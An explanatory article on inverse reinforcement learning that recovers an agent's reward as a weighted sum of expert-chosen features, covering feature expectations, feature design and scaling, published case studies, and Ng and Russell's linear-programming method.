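# Recovering an agent's reward as a weighted sum of chosen features

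## What does it mean to recover a reward as a weighted sum of features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its decisions, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a machine. An observer records the agent's behaviour, assumes that the behaviour serves some goal, and looks for a numerical score, called the reward, under which the behaviour makes sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm works out how to get as much of it as possible.

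A reward could assign any number to any situation, so the observer has to restrict the search. One common restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, which someone who knows the domain has listed in advance. For a driver choosing a route, the features might be minutes on the road and the number of turns. Recovering the reward then means finding the weights, which represent how much, if at all, the driver cares about each feature.

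### The decision model

Observers can model an agent's situation in several ways. The most popular by far, according to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices that follow one another in time. It has these parts:

- a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, such as which road the car is on;
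- a set of actions, such as turning left or driving on;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent takes a certain action in a certain state;
- a reward, which assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action;
- usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received immediately.

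A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect. This is an expectation because both the transitions and the policy may involve chance. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. If the reward and the transition probabilities are known, standard algorithms can compute an optimal or near-optimal policy.

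A feature is a number computed from a state or an action. In the driving example of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one feature indicates whether the car has just hit another car and a second indicates whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature has a weight, the number that multiplies it in the reward. With k features φ₁ to φₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the reward for taking action a in state s is

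R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a).

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The agent seeks features with positive weights and avoids features with negative weights. For features that agents avoid, it is often easier to use a cost weight, which is the same number with its sign reversed.

This reward is linear in the features, but it need not be linear in the raw state. For example, one feature could be the square of a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and giving it a negative weight penalizes large deviations far more than small ones. The person who chooses the features must build in any nonlinearity the problem needs, because the weights can only scale the features before they are added up.

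### What the observer has and what the observer wants

In the standard version of the inverse problem, the observer knows the MDP's states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, as well as the features, but not the reward. The observer also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the agent's states and actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, stresses that these recordings never include the reward. The observer has to infer the weight vector w.

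Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that "best explains" the demonstrations. Which reward does so depends on what we assume about the agent. If we assume that it always acts optimally, a good w is one under which no other policy would have done better. If we assume that it makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose it more reward, a good w is one that makes the recorded choices probable. The two assumptions lead to different fitting methods, but both use the same algebra.

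### Why a policy shrinks to a short list of numbers

Suppose the reward is w·φ. Then the value V(π) of a policy π simplifies in three lines. Here E is the expectation when the agent follows π, and the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

```
V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]         definition of value
     = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]       the reward written out
     = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]     w is constant, so it moves outside
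```

The expectation in the last line is the vector of feature expectations, μ(π). It has one entry per feature, and each entry is the discounted total of that feature that the agent can expect to accumulate under π. So

V(π) = w·μ(π).

Abbeel and Ng built their method on this identity. The weights represent what the agent wants and contain no information about roads or traffic. The feature expectations describe what the agent's behaviour brings about. They depend on the policy and the transitions, so an observer can compute them without knowing the weights.

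Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with four possible moves in each cell. A policy on that grid specifies a move for each of 16,384 cells. They used 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, so given the weights, 64 numbers per policy are enough to compute its value. Two policies with the same 64 numbers have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they make different moves in many cells.

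Policies with similar feature expectations also have similar values. If π₁ and π₂ are two policies, the difference between their values is w·(μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)), which is at most the length of w times the distance between the two μ vectors. Abbeel and Ng limit w to length 1 at most, so two policies whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other differ in value by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. A learner can therefore find a policy that does about as well as the agent without identifying the agent's weights, which is why Abbeel and Ng guarantee good performance but not recovery of the true reward.

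The observer can also estimate the agent's feature expectations without knowing its policy, by adding up the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging these sums over all demonstrations. The calculation uses only states the agent visited.

### Three routes to work

A small example shows how much an observer can infer from one choice. A driver can take one of three routes from home to work. Route A takes 10 minutes and has 4 turns, route B takes 13 minutes and has 1 turn, and route C takes 16 minutes and has no turns. The driver takes route B.

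This commute is a very simple MDP. The driver makes one choice, at home, and each action leads with certainty along its route to work, where the process stops. The expectations are therefore just the totals for each route. Because the journey ends, these totals are finite even with γ = 1. The features are minutes and turns, and the feature expectations of the three policies are (10, 4), (13, 1) and (16, 0).

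Suppose each minute lowers the reward by 1 and each turn lowers it by c, so one turn counts as much as c minutes. The reward weights are then −1 and −c, and the value of each route is −(minutes + c × turns).

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 + 4c |
| B | 13 | 1 | 13 + c |
| C | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Route B beats A if 13 + c < 10 + 4c, which simplifies to c > 1. Route B beats C if 13 + c < 16, or c < 3. So anybody who takes B as the single best route counts a turn as between 1 and 3 minutes. For instance, at c = 2, the totals for A, B and C are 18, 15 and 16.

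The choice of B does not single out any value inside that range. If the driver always picks the best route, a hundred more mornings on B would not narrow it. The limits come from the routes the driver passed up, the lower one from A and the upper one from C. Without C, the choice of B would show only that the driver considers a turn worse than an extra minute of driving, and the observer could not rule out that a turn is as bad as an extra hour.

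Setting the price of a minute at 1 may look like an extra assumption, but it only fixes the unit. Doubling both weights doubles every total and leaves the ranking alone. Even the sign follows from the behaviour. Call the reward weight on minutes m and the reward weight on turns n, and allow both to be positive or negative. For B to beat A, m must be greater than n. For B to beat C, n must be greater than 3m. Together these require m to be greater than 3m, which is possible only if m is negative. A driver who enjoyed long journeys would not have taken B, so the observer learns that this one dislikes minutes without having to assume it. (Setting both weights to zero makes all three routes tie, and so "explains" any behaviour at all. Fitting methods need some way to exclude that answer.)

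The identity also applies to a driver who tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C. The driver's feature expectations are the average of those for A and C, (13, 2). B takes the same number of minutes with one fewer turn, so it is better than the coin toss for anyone who minds turns at all, whatever the exact weights are.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

An observer who only wants to reproduce the driver's habits could just record "takes B". This is the simplest form of imitation learning, which fits a rule from states to actions directly. One advantage is that it doesn't assume the agent is pursuing anything. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have the same two options. "Reduced-form" models summarise behaviour without assuming rationality, while "structural" models assume rationality to infer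 preferences.

The main reason to accept the extra assumption is that it helps predict what an agent will do when circumstances change. Suppose that roadworks add 2 minutes to route B. Its total rises to 15 + c, which is more than C's 16 whenever c is above 1, as it is for every driver in the range. Copying the driver's habit would keep the car on B. An observer who inferred the range for c can predict that the driver will leave B, but not which route the driver will take instead, because A is best if a turn counts for less than 1.5 minutes and C is best if it counts for more.

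Abbeel and Ng write that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the idea that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi similarly argue that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward carries over. This is true of the agent's true reward but less certain for a reward that an algorithm has inferred, since Rawat and Rust show that two rewards can fit the same behaviour perfectly and still predict different behaviour once the transitions change.

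Economists recover rewards mainly to predict how people would respond to a change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other rates, which they could not have done by only copying present behaviour. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of concerns routes, like the example above. A team working with Google Maps data fitted a preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and used it to recommend routes that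 were 16 to 24% better on their measure of quality.

A second reason is that people often cannot write the reward down themselves. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a motorway driver balances: following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently state the weights. Engineers therefore adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Demonstrating the task is easier, and the demonstration reflects the trade-offs.

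Sometimes the observer wants to know the weights themselves, rather than use them to train a robot or imitate someone. Kang gives the example of a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions to measure how they implicitly trade risk against benefit.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers reached the inverse problem first, through control theory, which studies how to steer a physical system such as an aircraft. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) started from an optimal policy and a problem's constraints and looked for the criterion or criteria behind that policy. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead credits the first formulation to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Kalman's paper gave a complete analysis of one important case, systems with linear dynamics, a single control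 and a cost built from squares and products of the state variables. He looked for all the costs under which a given control rule would be optimal, which shows that he did not expect a single answer.

Kalman's costs are already weighted sums, with the squares and products as features and their coefficients as weights. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, tried to compute such weights for people. They took published mathematical models of people using a control to keep a displayed error close to zero, and worked out what cost each model would minimise. In their simplest case, the error decays by itself at a rate α, and the person corrects it with a strength K per unit of error. If the weight on control effort is set to 1, the implied weight on squared error is K(K + 2α). They had to fix one weight because the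 equations could not determine them all, just as the driver's choice cannot determine the weight on a minute and the weight on a turn separately.

The results for more complicated models were discouraging. Several weights came out negative, as if the operators had wanted larger errors, and Obermayer and Muckler found little consistency in the numbers. They had data from very few people, generally one per condition, so they could conclude little about human control. They suggested that the operators might have been minimising something other than squared error, or responding to quantities that the fitted models left out. In one case they added a missing quantity to the model with a moderate weight, and the negative result went away.

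Economists worked on the problem separately. Rawat and Rust trace structural estimation, the inference of preferences from economic behaviour, to work at the Cowles Foundation in the 1940s. Daniel McFadden developed a statistical model of single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in an MDP in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Economists in this tradition often write the reward as a weighted sum of known functions, and Rawat and Rust note that the IRL literature calls these functions features.

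In machine learning, the subject starts with Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 1998 and called it inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi report that Russell had in mind, among other things, computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are difficult to specify by hand. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. A table can hold one reward per state when there are few states, but not when there are infinitely many. For that case, the paper writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which covers every state with a fixed number of unknowns.

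These research communities had little contact for a long time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) noted that their methods were similar and called for more exchange between them. Kang has since presented a proof that the standard economic model of sequential choice and a leading version of IRL imply exactly the same behaviour for the same reward, if both use matching conventions for scale. Choices that look random come from influences that the agent can see and the observer cannot in the economic model, and from a preference for varied behaviour in the IRL model. Records of states and actions alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

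## How does an expert choose the features?

The learner can change only the weights, so the choice of features settles much of the result before the fitting starts. Arora and Doshi give two requirements: the features should cover every concern in the agent's true reward, and they should tell those concerns apart. For example, a list with only travel time on it leaves out a driver's dislike of turns. Adding the number of turns fixes that, except in a town where routes differ only in their turns and every turn adds one minute, because an observer there couldn't tell a dislike of turns from a dislike of longer travel times.

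In practice, the observer must also be able to compute each feature for both the option the agent took and the ones it rejected. In the commute example, the limits on the weight of a turn came from routes A and C, which the driver never drove.

Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) noted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds* that people applying IRL typically chose features ad hoc and did not test the alternatives. They built software to compare several feature sets in large simulations of a robot moving through a crowd.

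### Listing what the agent may care about

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to list the features. The method is meant for people who design rewards for machines, and its weights come from asking a person to compare outcomes, but the early steps also suit an observer. The expert writes down every objective that comes to mind, asks why each one matters, writes down the answers, and repeats this until the answers cover the original list. In the paper's driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become saving time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" become saving money.

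Experts choose features that predict an agent's behavior better when they ask why the agent seeks or avoids something. A driver who avoids traffic only to save time will take a busy road if it is still the quickest. A reward with a weight on traffic and none on time would wrongly predict that this driver avoids the busy road.

A designer can choose features by introspection, but an observer has to guess at somebody else's reasons, so evidence about the agents helps. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, collected some before they built their model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They cite an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 routes, driven by 102 people, were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The planner's errors about travel time may explain some of the other 65%, but that is a large share for a model with time as its only feature to leave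 unexplained.

They also surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in the city. Each student looked at four maps with familiar start and end points, and chose a route under six conditions: early on a weekday, morning rush hour, Saturday noon, evening rush hour, after snow, and at night. On the map the students knew best there were seven routes, and no route ever won more than eight votes. Only six students kept to one route in all six conditions. Eleven used two routes and four used three. The students then rated some driving situations:

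| Situation | Dislike | Don't care | Like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the interstate | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Exceeding the speed limit | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Exploring an unfamiliar area | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Being stuck behind a slow driver | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Taking a longer route without stops | 4 | 3 | 14 |

Ziebart and colleagues asked the taxi drivers to rate how strongly various things influence route choice, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strongly). Accidents (4.50) and construction (4.42) rated highest, followed by time of day (4.31) and sporting events (4.27), and weather came last (3.62). The team then added features for accidents, congestion, closures, time of day and day of the week. They list none for weather or sporting events, although the drivers rated sporting events almost as highly as time of day.

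A survey of this kind can only suggest features. People may misjudge what influences their behaviour, and 21 students are a small and rather uniform group, as the researchers acknowledged. Published research on behaviour can also suggest features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian-Robot Coordination* (Gonon and Billard, 2023) used a feature that anticipates collisions because earlier empirical work suggested that pedestrians do so.

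### Turning a concern into a number

Some concerns are easy to measure. Shi and Knox measure saving time by trip duration in seconds, and saving money by trip cost in dollars. Other concerns need a stand-in, such as peak acceleration for the risk of collision. If a concern has no stand-in, they advise breaking it into more concrete parts. If a stand-in exists but nobody can observe it at the time, they advise measuring something that causes it.

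The expert then has to decide what form the number should take. An indicator is 1 if something happens and 0 otherwise, so its weight is the change in reward from one event. Indicators suit things like collisions, where the main question is whether one occurred. The weight on a continuous feature is the change in reward per unit, which is the same for every unit. In the commute example, the eleventh minute lowers the reward by as much as the sixteenth. If the driver minds each extra minute more as the journey gets longer, no weight on this feature can represent that.

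One remedy is to divide the quantity into bins and give each bin its own feature, and therefore its own weight. Ziebart and colleagues counted the miles a route spends on roads in each of four speed categories, from below 24 mph to above 55 mph, so the reward per mile can rise or fall in any pattern from one category to the next. The drawbacks are more weights to fit, less data for each one, and a sudden jump at every boundary.

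An expert can instead use powers of a quantity as features, which makes the reward a smooth curve. Suppose x is a robot's position along a corridor. With x as the only feature, the reward w₁x is always highest at one end, so the model cannot represent a preference for the middle. With x² added, the reward w₁x + w₂x² has a peak at x = −w₁/(2w₂) whenever w₂ is negative, and the learner can find the preferred position by fitting the two weights. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that raw state variables are not rich enough to serve as features in continuous problems, and use polynomials as candidate features.

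Sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another. A weighted sum cannot express this unless the list includes a product of the two, called an interaction. Ziebart and colleagues made copies of their road features that are active only at certain times of day or on certain days. A driver who likes the interstate except at rush hour then has one weight for interstate miles and an additional weight for interstate miles at rush hour. These features and live traffic reports together raised the share of turns the model predicted correctly from 91.0% to 93.2%.

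*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) models how fraudsters choose their next payment and tests interactions separately. One interaction equals 1 only if the payment system has just rejected a payment as risky and the fraudster then switches cards but keeps the same device. He, Han and colleagues used the fitted reward to generate synthetic fraud, trained fraud detectors on it, and measured how reliably each detector ranked fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. The synthetic data improved their main detector by 0.39 percentage points when the reward included interactions, but made it 0.26 points worse when they were left out. The other three detectors also did better with interactions included. This evidence is indirect because the test measured how useful the synthetic data was, not how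 accurate the weights were.

### States, actions and signs

An expert needs features that depend on the action when two actions lead to the same place but earn different rewards, because features of the state alone, such as the distance to the kerb, cannot separate them. In John Rust's study of bus engines, one feature can indicate that the manager replaces the engine, and its weight is then a replacement cost, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out. Other problems need features that combine the state and the action. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) uses a sailing problem in which the reward for a leg depends on the boat's heading relative to the wind. The six features have true weights of −1, −2, −3, −4, −3 and −100,000. The last weight is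 for sailing "into" the wind, and is large enough to forbid it in effect.

An expert who is sure that the agent dislikes something can fix the sign of its weight in advance. Shi and Knox define every variable so that more is better and allow only weights of zero or above. This rules out absurd answers and reduces the data needed, but if the expert is wrong, the weight will tend to stop at zero, which hides the mistake. In the student survey, nobody liked being stuck behind a slow driver, so fixing that sign is safe. But nine students disliked exploring unfamiliar areas and eight liked it, so neither sign suits everyone, and a single weight for the whole group could come out near zero even though most of its members have a preference.

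### Features for an expert who knows little

An expert who has no idea what the agent cares about can instead use a general-purpose basis, a set of functions that can add up to almost any smooth shape. In a navigation experiment on a two-dimensional grid, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used radial basis functions, whose value depends only on the distance from a fixed centre. The usual example is a Gaussian bump, which peaks at its centre and fades with distance. A grid of such bumps covers the map, and the weights raise or lower the reward around each centre.

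The number of bumps grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten along each axis make 100 on a flat map and a million in a problem with six state variables. The weights are also hard to interpret or reuse. They may show that the agent likes the north-east corner, but not why, and they are useless on a different map. By contrast, a weight on highway miles applies to any highway, including those that no driver in the data has used. Ziebart and colleagues combined both approaches, using a few meaningful road features plus a separate feature for each of more than 300,000 road segments to account for whatever the meaningful ones missed.

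Language models can now propose features, and other methods search for them automatically, but somebody still has to decide which candidates to allow.

### Setting the scale

Changing the units of a feature changes its weight. If a feature becomes k times larger, a weight k times smaller gives the same reward. For example, a commuter might dislike one turn as much as 2 minutes of driving. With time in minutes, the weights on time and turns are −1 and −2, which makes turns look more important. With time in hours, the same preferences give weights of −60 and −2, and time looks far more important.

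Many methods penalise large weights, so the choice of units often affects the fit in practice, even though it does not in principle. Ziebart and colleagues subtract a multiple of each squared weight from the quantity they maximise, to stop very specialised features from forcing a perfect match to the training data. The method of He and colleagues also uses a squared penalty, and it puts a hard limit on each weight. Both the penalty and the limit treat a weight of 60 as much more extreme than a weight of 1, even when the two represent the same preference in different units.

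The three routes show how much this can distort the answer. Suppose the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better routes are more likely, as for a noisily rational agent. The driver always takes B. The learner picks the weights that maximise the logarithm of B's probability minus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights.

| Unit of time | Weight on time | Weight on turns | One turn counts as | Most probable route |
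|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −1.98 | −3.05 | 1.5 minutes | B (91%) |
| Hours | −0.78 | −0.29 | 22 minutes | C (47%) |

When time is measured in hours, the penalty keeps the weight on time so small that time barely affects the learned reward. Under that reward, a turn is as bad as 22 minutes, although the driver's choice of B over C shows that a turn is less bad than 3 minutes. The learned reward also predicts the wrong route.

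Neu and Szepesvári found a similar weakness in Abbeel and Ng's method, which looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the agent's. How close they are depends on the units. Two routes that differ only by half an hour are 30 apart in minutes but 0.5 apart in hours, and the guarantee about their values holds only if the true weights are small in the units used. Neu and Szepesvári tested this on small grid worlds with five features. They mixed the features with a random matrix, which kept the true reward an exact weighted sum of the features. The average error of a version of Abbeel and Ng's method rose from 0.047 to 0.070, but the results with the original features varied so widely that this comparison alone is weak evidence. When they instead added random noise to the features, the error rose to 0.247. The error of their own method, which compares actions rather than feature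 totals, stayed below 0.02 throughout.

As a precaution, experts usually put all features on a common scale before fitting. Min–max normalisation subtracts each feature's smallest value and divides by its range, so every feature runs from 0 to 1. On the three routes, minutes range from 10 to 16 and turns from 0 to 4, so the commuter with original weights of −1 and −2 has normalised weights of −6 and −8.

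These numbers are easier to compare, since each is the most that its feature can change the value of a route. But they do not measure how much each feature matters to the driver. If somebody added a 40-minute detour to the data, the range of minutes would grow from 6 to 30 and the weight on time would become −30, even though the driver's preferences had not changed. A ratio in natural units, such as 2 minutes per turn, would stay the same.

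### Checking for variation and removing duplicates

A feature is informative only if it differs between the agent's options. If all three routes crossed two bridges, the driver's choice would carry no information about the weight on bridges. A feature can also vary among the options but not among the ones the agent chooses. If there were also a toll road that the driver never took, the observer could work out a minimum penalty for the toll but no maximum.

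Recorded behaviour may leave out the situations that matter most. The drivers recorded for *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) were almost always at cruising speed, but the planner would have to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Morales and Ferreri therefore drew a quarter of their samples from moments when the vehicle was moving at less than 0.6 metres per second. Without such samples, they write, the fit does not determine how much to penalise standing still.

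When features duplicate each other, several sets of weights give the same reward. In the taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues sort the miles of each route by road type, again by speed, and again by number of lanes. In their sample, each of the three sets of bins adds up to the same 5.6 miles, so adding 1 to every road-type weight and subtracting 1 from every speed weight leaves the reward unchanged. The penalty on squared weights picks one set of weights for convenience, not because of anything the drivers did.

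Shi and Knox remove duplicates with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. A variable is covered if it is on the list, or if it has causes in the diagram and all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest list that covers every important variable. This may suit a designer, but an observer should be careful with it. Replacing journey time with the traffic and roadworks that cause it reverses the step of asking why, and the weights will mislead as soon as traffic affects journey time differently.

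### A feature set for riding side by side

Morales and Ferreri's planner steers two single-seat electric vehicles so that their passengers can talk. Ten pairs of people drove such vehicles around an office corridor for 409 minutes while talking. At each sampled moment, the planner generates possible motions for the next 3 seconds, and the learner fits weights that make the driver's actual motion probable.

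Most features measure the distance from a preferred value, because the drivers wanted an intermediate gap between them. The preferred gap depends on nearby obstacles, and the preferred speed depends on how sharply the path curves. Each deviation is divided by a scale so that equal weights have roughly equal influence. The numbers below are cost weights, except the one for progress, which is a reward weight.

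| Feature | Reason | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's bearing, compared with directly abreast | conversation | 0.133 | 0.53 |
| Separation, compared with preferred distance | conversation | 0.3 m | 2.00 |
| Speed, compared with preferred speed | comfort | 0.2 m/s | 3.00 |
| Acceleration | comfort | 0.2 m/s² | 1.05 |
| Distance from own lane | keeping to the route | 0.3 m | 1.91 |
| Sideways position, compared with lane position | keeping to the route | 0.203 m | 6.00 |
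| Heading relative to the lane | keeping to the route | 0.092 rad | 3.00 |
| Progress along the route | avoiding a standstill | 2 m | 0.95 |

Four more features have a weight of zero. One is how far ahead the partner is, which can be calculated from the bearing and the separation.

Morales and Ferreri tested the weights by refitting the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers and predicting that pair's choices. On a scale where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance, the driver's real choice ranked at 0.898 on average. They also compared the fitted weights with equal ones. The average log-likelihood of a choice, which is higher for better predictions, was −4.774 for random guessing, −3.786 for equal weights and −3.346 for fitted weights. Equal weights achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement over guessing, so most of the predictive power came from the choice of features, preferred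 values and scales.

The researchers did not compare this list of features with another, and one of its assumptions was wrong. The model has a single preferred separation in each context, but the drivers alternated between a close diagonal formation, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and a wide one, about 1.41 metres apart. The planner settled at about 1.16 metres, which matched neither formation. Bins could have represented two preferred distances, but not a rule for when to switch between them. The preferred speed was also misleading at first. The vehicles could not exceed 1.24 metres per second, so the recordings could not show how fast people wanted to go.

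The planner uses the weights in the table, several of which differ from the fitted ones. Fitting to single moments doesn't account for problems that build up over a whole journey, such as the vehicles swapping sides. The round values (2.00, 3.00, 6.00 and 3.00) were probably set by hand, so the column probably doesn't reflect only the drivers' preferences.

### A feature set for motorway driving

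In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) built simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. They sorted vehicles in drone recordings of motorways into three driving styles and fitted a separate reward to each. They scaled all ten features with min–max normalisation. Headway is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed of the one behind, so it is measured in time.

| Feature | Reason | Normal | Cautious | Aggressive |
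|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | efficiency | −1.36 | −2.86 | −4.41 |
| Forward acceleration | comfort | −0.64 | −1.18 | −2.85 |
| Sideways acceleration | comfort | 4.49 | 2.90 | 10.10 |
| Forward jerk (change in acceleration) | comfort | −3.28 | −2.82 | 6.19 |
| Distance from lane centre | comfort | 1.38 | 1.98 | 7.46 |
| Rate of change of that distance | comfort | −2.80 | −3.75 | −8.43 |
| Headway to the vehicle ahead | safety | −0.52 | 0.17 | −1.30 |
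| Headway of the vehicle behind | safety | 0.29 | −0.02 | 1.58 |
| Left lane available | safety | −0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Right lane available | safety | 0.45 | 0.26 | 2.84 |

Wang and colleagues did not fix the signs of the weights in advance, and several came out opposite to what the reason for including the feature implied. All three groups of drivers appear to dislike speed, which was included to represent efficiency, and the aggressive drivers appear to dislike it most. All three also appear to seek sideways acceleration, which was included to represent discomfort. These weights may reflect something missing from the feature list, such as the wish to overtake.

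Wang and colleagues interpret the large weights in the aggressive column as a taste for abrupt lane changes and for driving off-centre, but there are reasons to doubt this. The aggressive group contains 7 vehicles, against 7,776 normal and 2,297 cautious ones. Nearly all its weights are larger than those of the other groups, and in this kind of model, scaling up every weight by the same factor makes the agent more consistent without changing its preferences. The weight on sideways acceleration is 2.3 times the weight on speed for aggressive drivers, compared with 3.3 times for normal ones. The low value that aggressive drivers place on headway is not independent evidence either, because headway was one of the two measures used to sort the vehicles into groups.

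The experiments compared ways of training a driver on these rewards but didn't add, remove or reshape any features, so the feature list remains an assumption. The list has no penalty for crashing or leaving the road, and ordinary motorway recordings contain hardly any examples from which to learn one. When Wang and colleagues trained drivers on the recordings and fitted rewards, without practice in a simulator, the simulated cars left the road at least 97% of the time. They attribute this partly to the missing penalties.

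## How are the weights fitted when the agent is assumed to act optimally?

If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour must be worth at least as much under its true weights as anything else it could have done. Each alternative therefore gives the learner an inequality that the weights must satisfy. The driver's choice of route B gave two such inequalities, which allowed each turn to count as anywhere between 1 and 3 minutes of travel time. The learner needs a further rule to choose a single set of weights from those that satisfy the inequalities. The usual rule is to take the weights under which the agent's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

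### The condition for a policy to be optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with a case where there are N states, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the agent's whole policy. The unknown reward is then a list R of N numbers. Let a₁ be whichever action the agent takes in each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and Pₐ is the same table for another action a.

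The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. Written for all states at once, with I as the identity matrix, this is

```
V = R + γP₁V,   so   V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R
```

The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable next states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives this from the standard equation for an optimal policy: P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting the expression for V gives the condition that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) presents as Ng and Russell's main theorem:

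```
(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0     for every other action a
```

The observer can calculate everything here except R, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves gives 75 inequalities for 25 unknowns.

Many rewards make the agent's policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. Requiring that policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requirement still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

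### Ng and Russell's linear program

To choose one reward, Ng and Russell take the gap in each state between the value of the agent's action and the value of the next-best action, then find the reward that makes the sum of these gaps over all states largest. They cap the size of each reward, because otherwise doubling R would double every gap and the sum would have no maximum.

They also prefer simple rewards, so they subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This penalty tends to set many rewards to exactly zero, so the behaviour is explained by nonzero rewards in only a few states. Above a critical value of λ, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the best R is zero everywhere. Just below that value, R jumps clearly away from zero, and Vaidyanath describes this as the best place to set λ.

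The problem is a linear program, meaning the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear, so standard software can solve it quickly. But the preferences for wide gaps and small rewards are heuristics, as Ng and Russell say. An agent's behaviour can be optimal by a narrow margin, and the recordings would not show this.

When there are too many states to list each one's reward in a table, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of basis functions. A policy's value is linear in the weights, so the inequalities that require the agent's policy to be optimal are linear too, and the learner can still fit the weights with a linear program.

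An infinite number of states gives an infinite number of inequalities, so the learner checks only a large sample of states. The chosen basis functions may also be unable to satisfy every inequality, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. Violating an inequality by a given amount counts twice as much against a set of weights as satisfying it by the same amount counts in its favour.

Ng and Russell tested this version on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced Gaussian functions of position only. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, they divided position and velocity into a grid of 120 by 120 states and used 5,000 states in the linear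 program. Shaz-5's reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reports that the fitted reward captures the structure of the true one. This case was favourable because the true reward changes only at the goal, which a function of position alone can represent.

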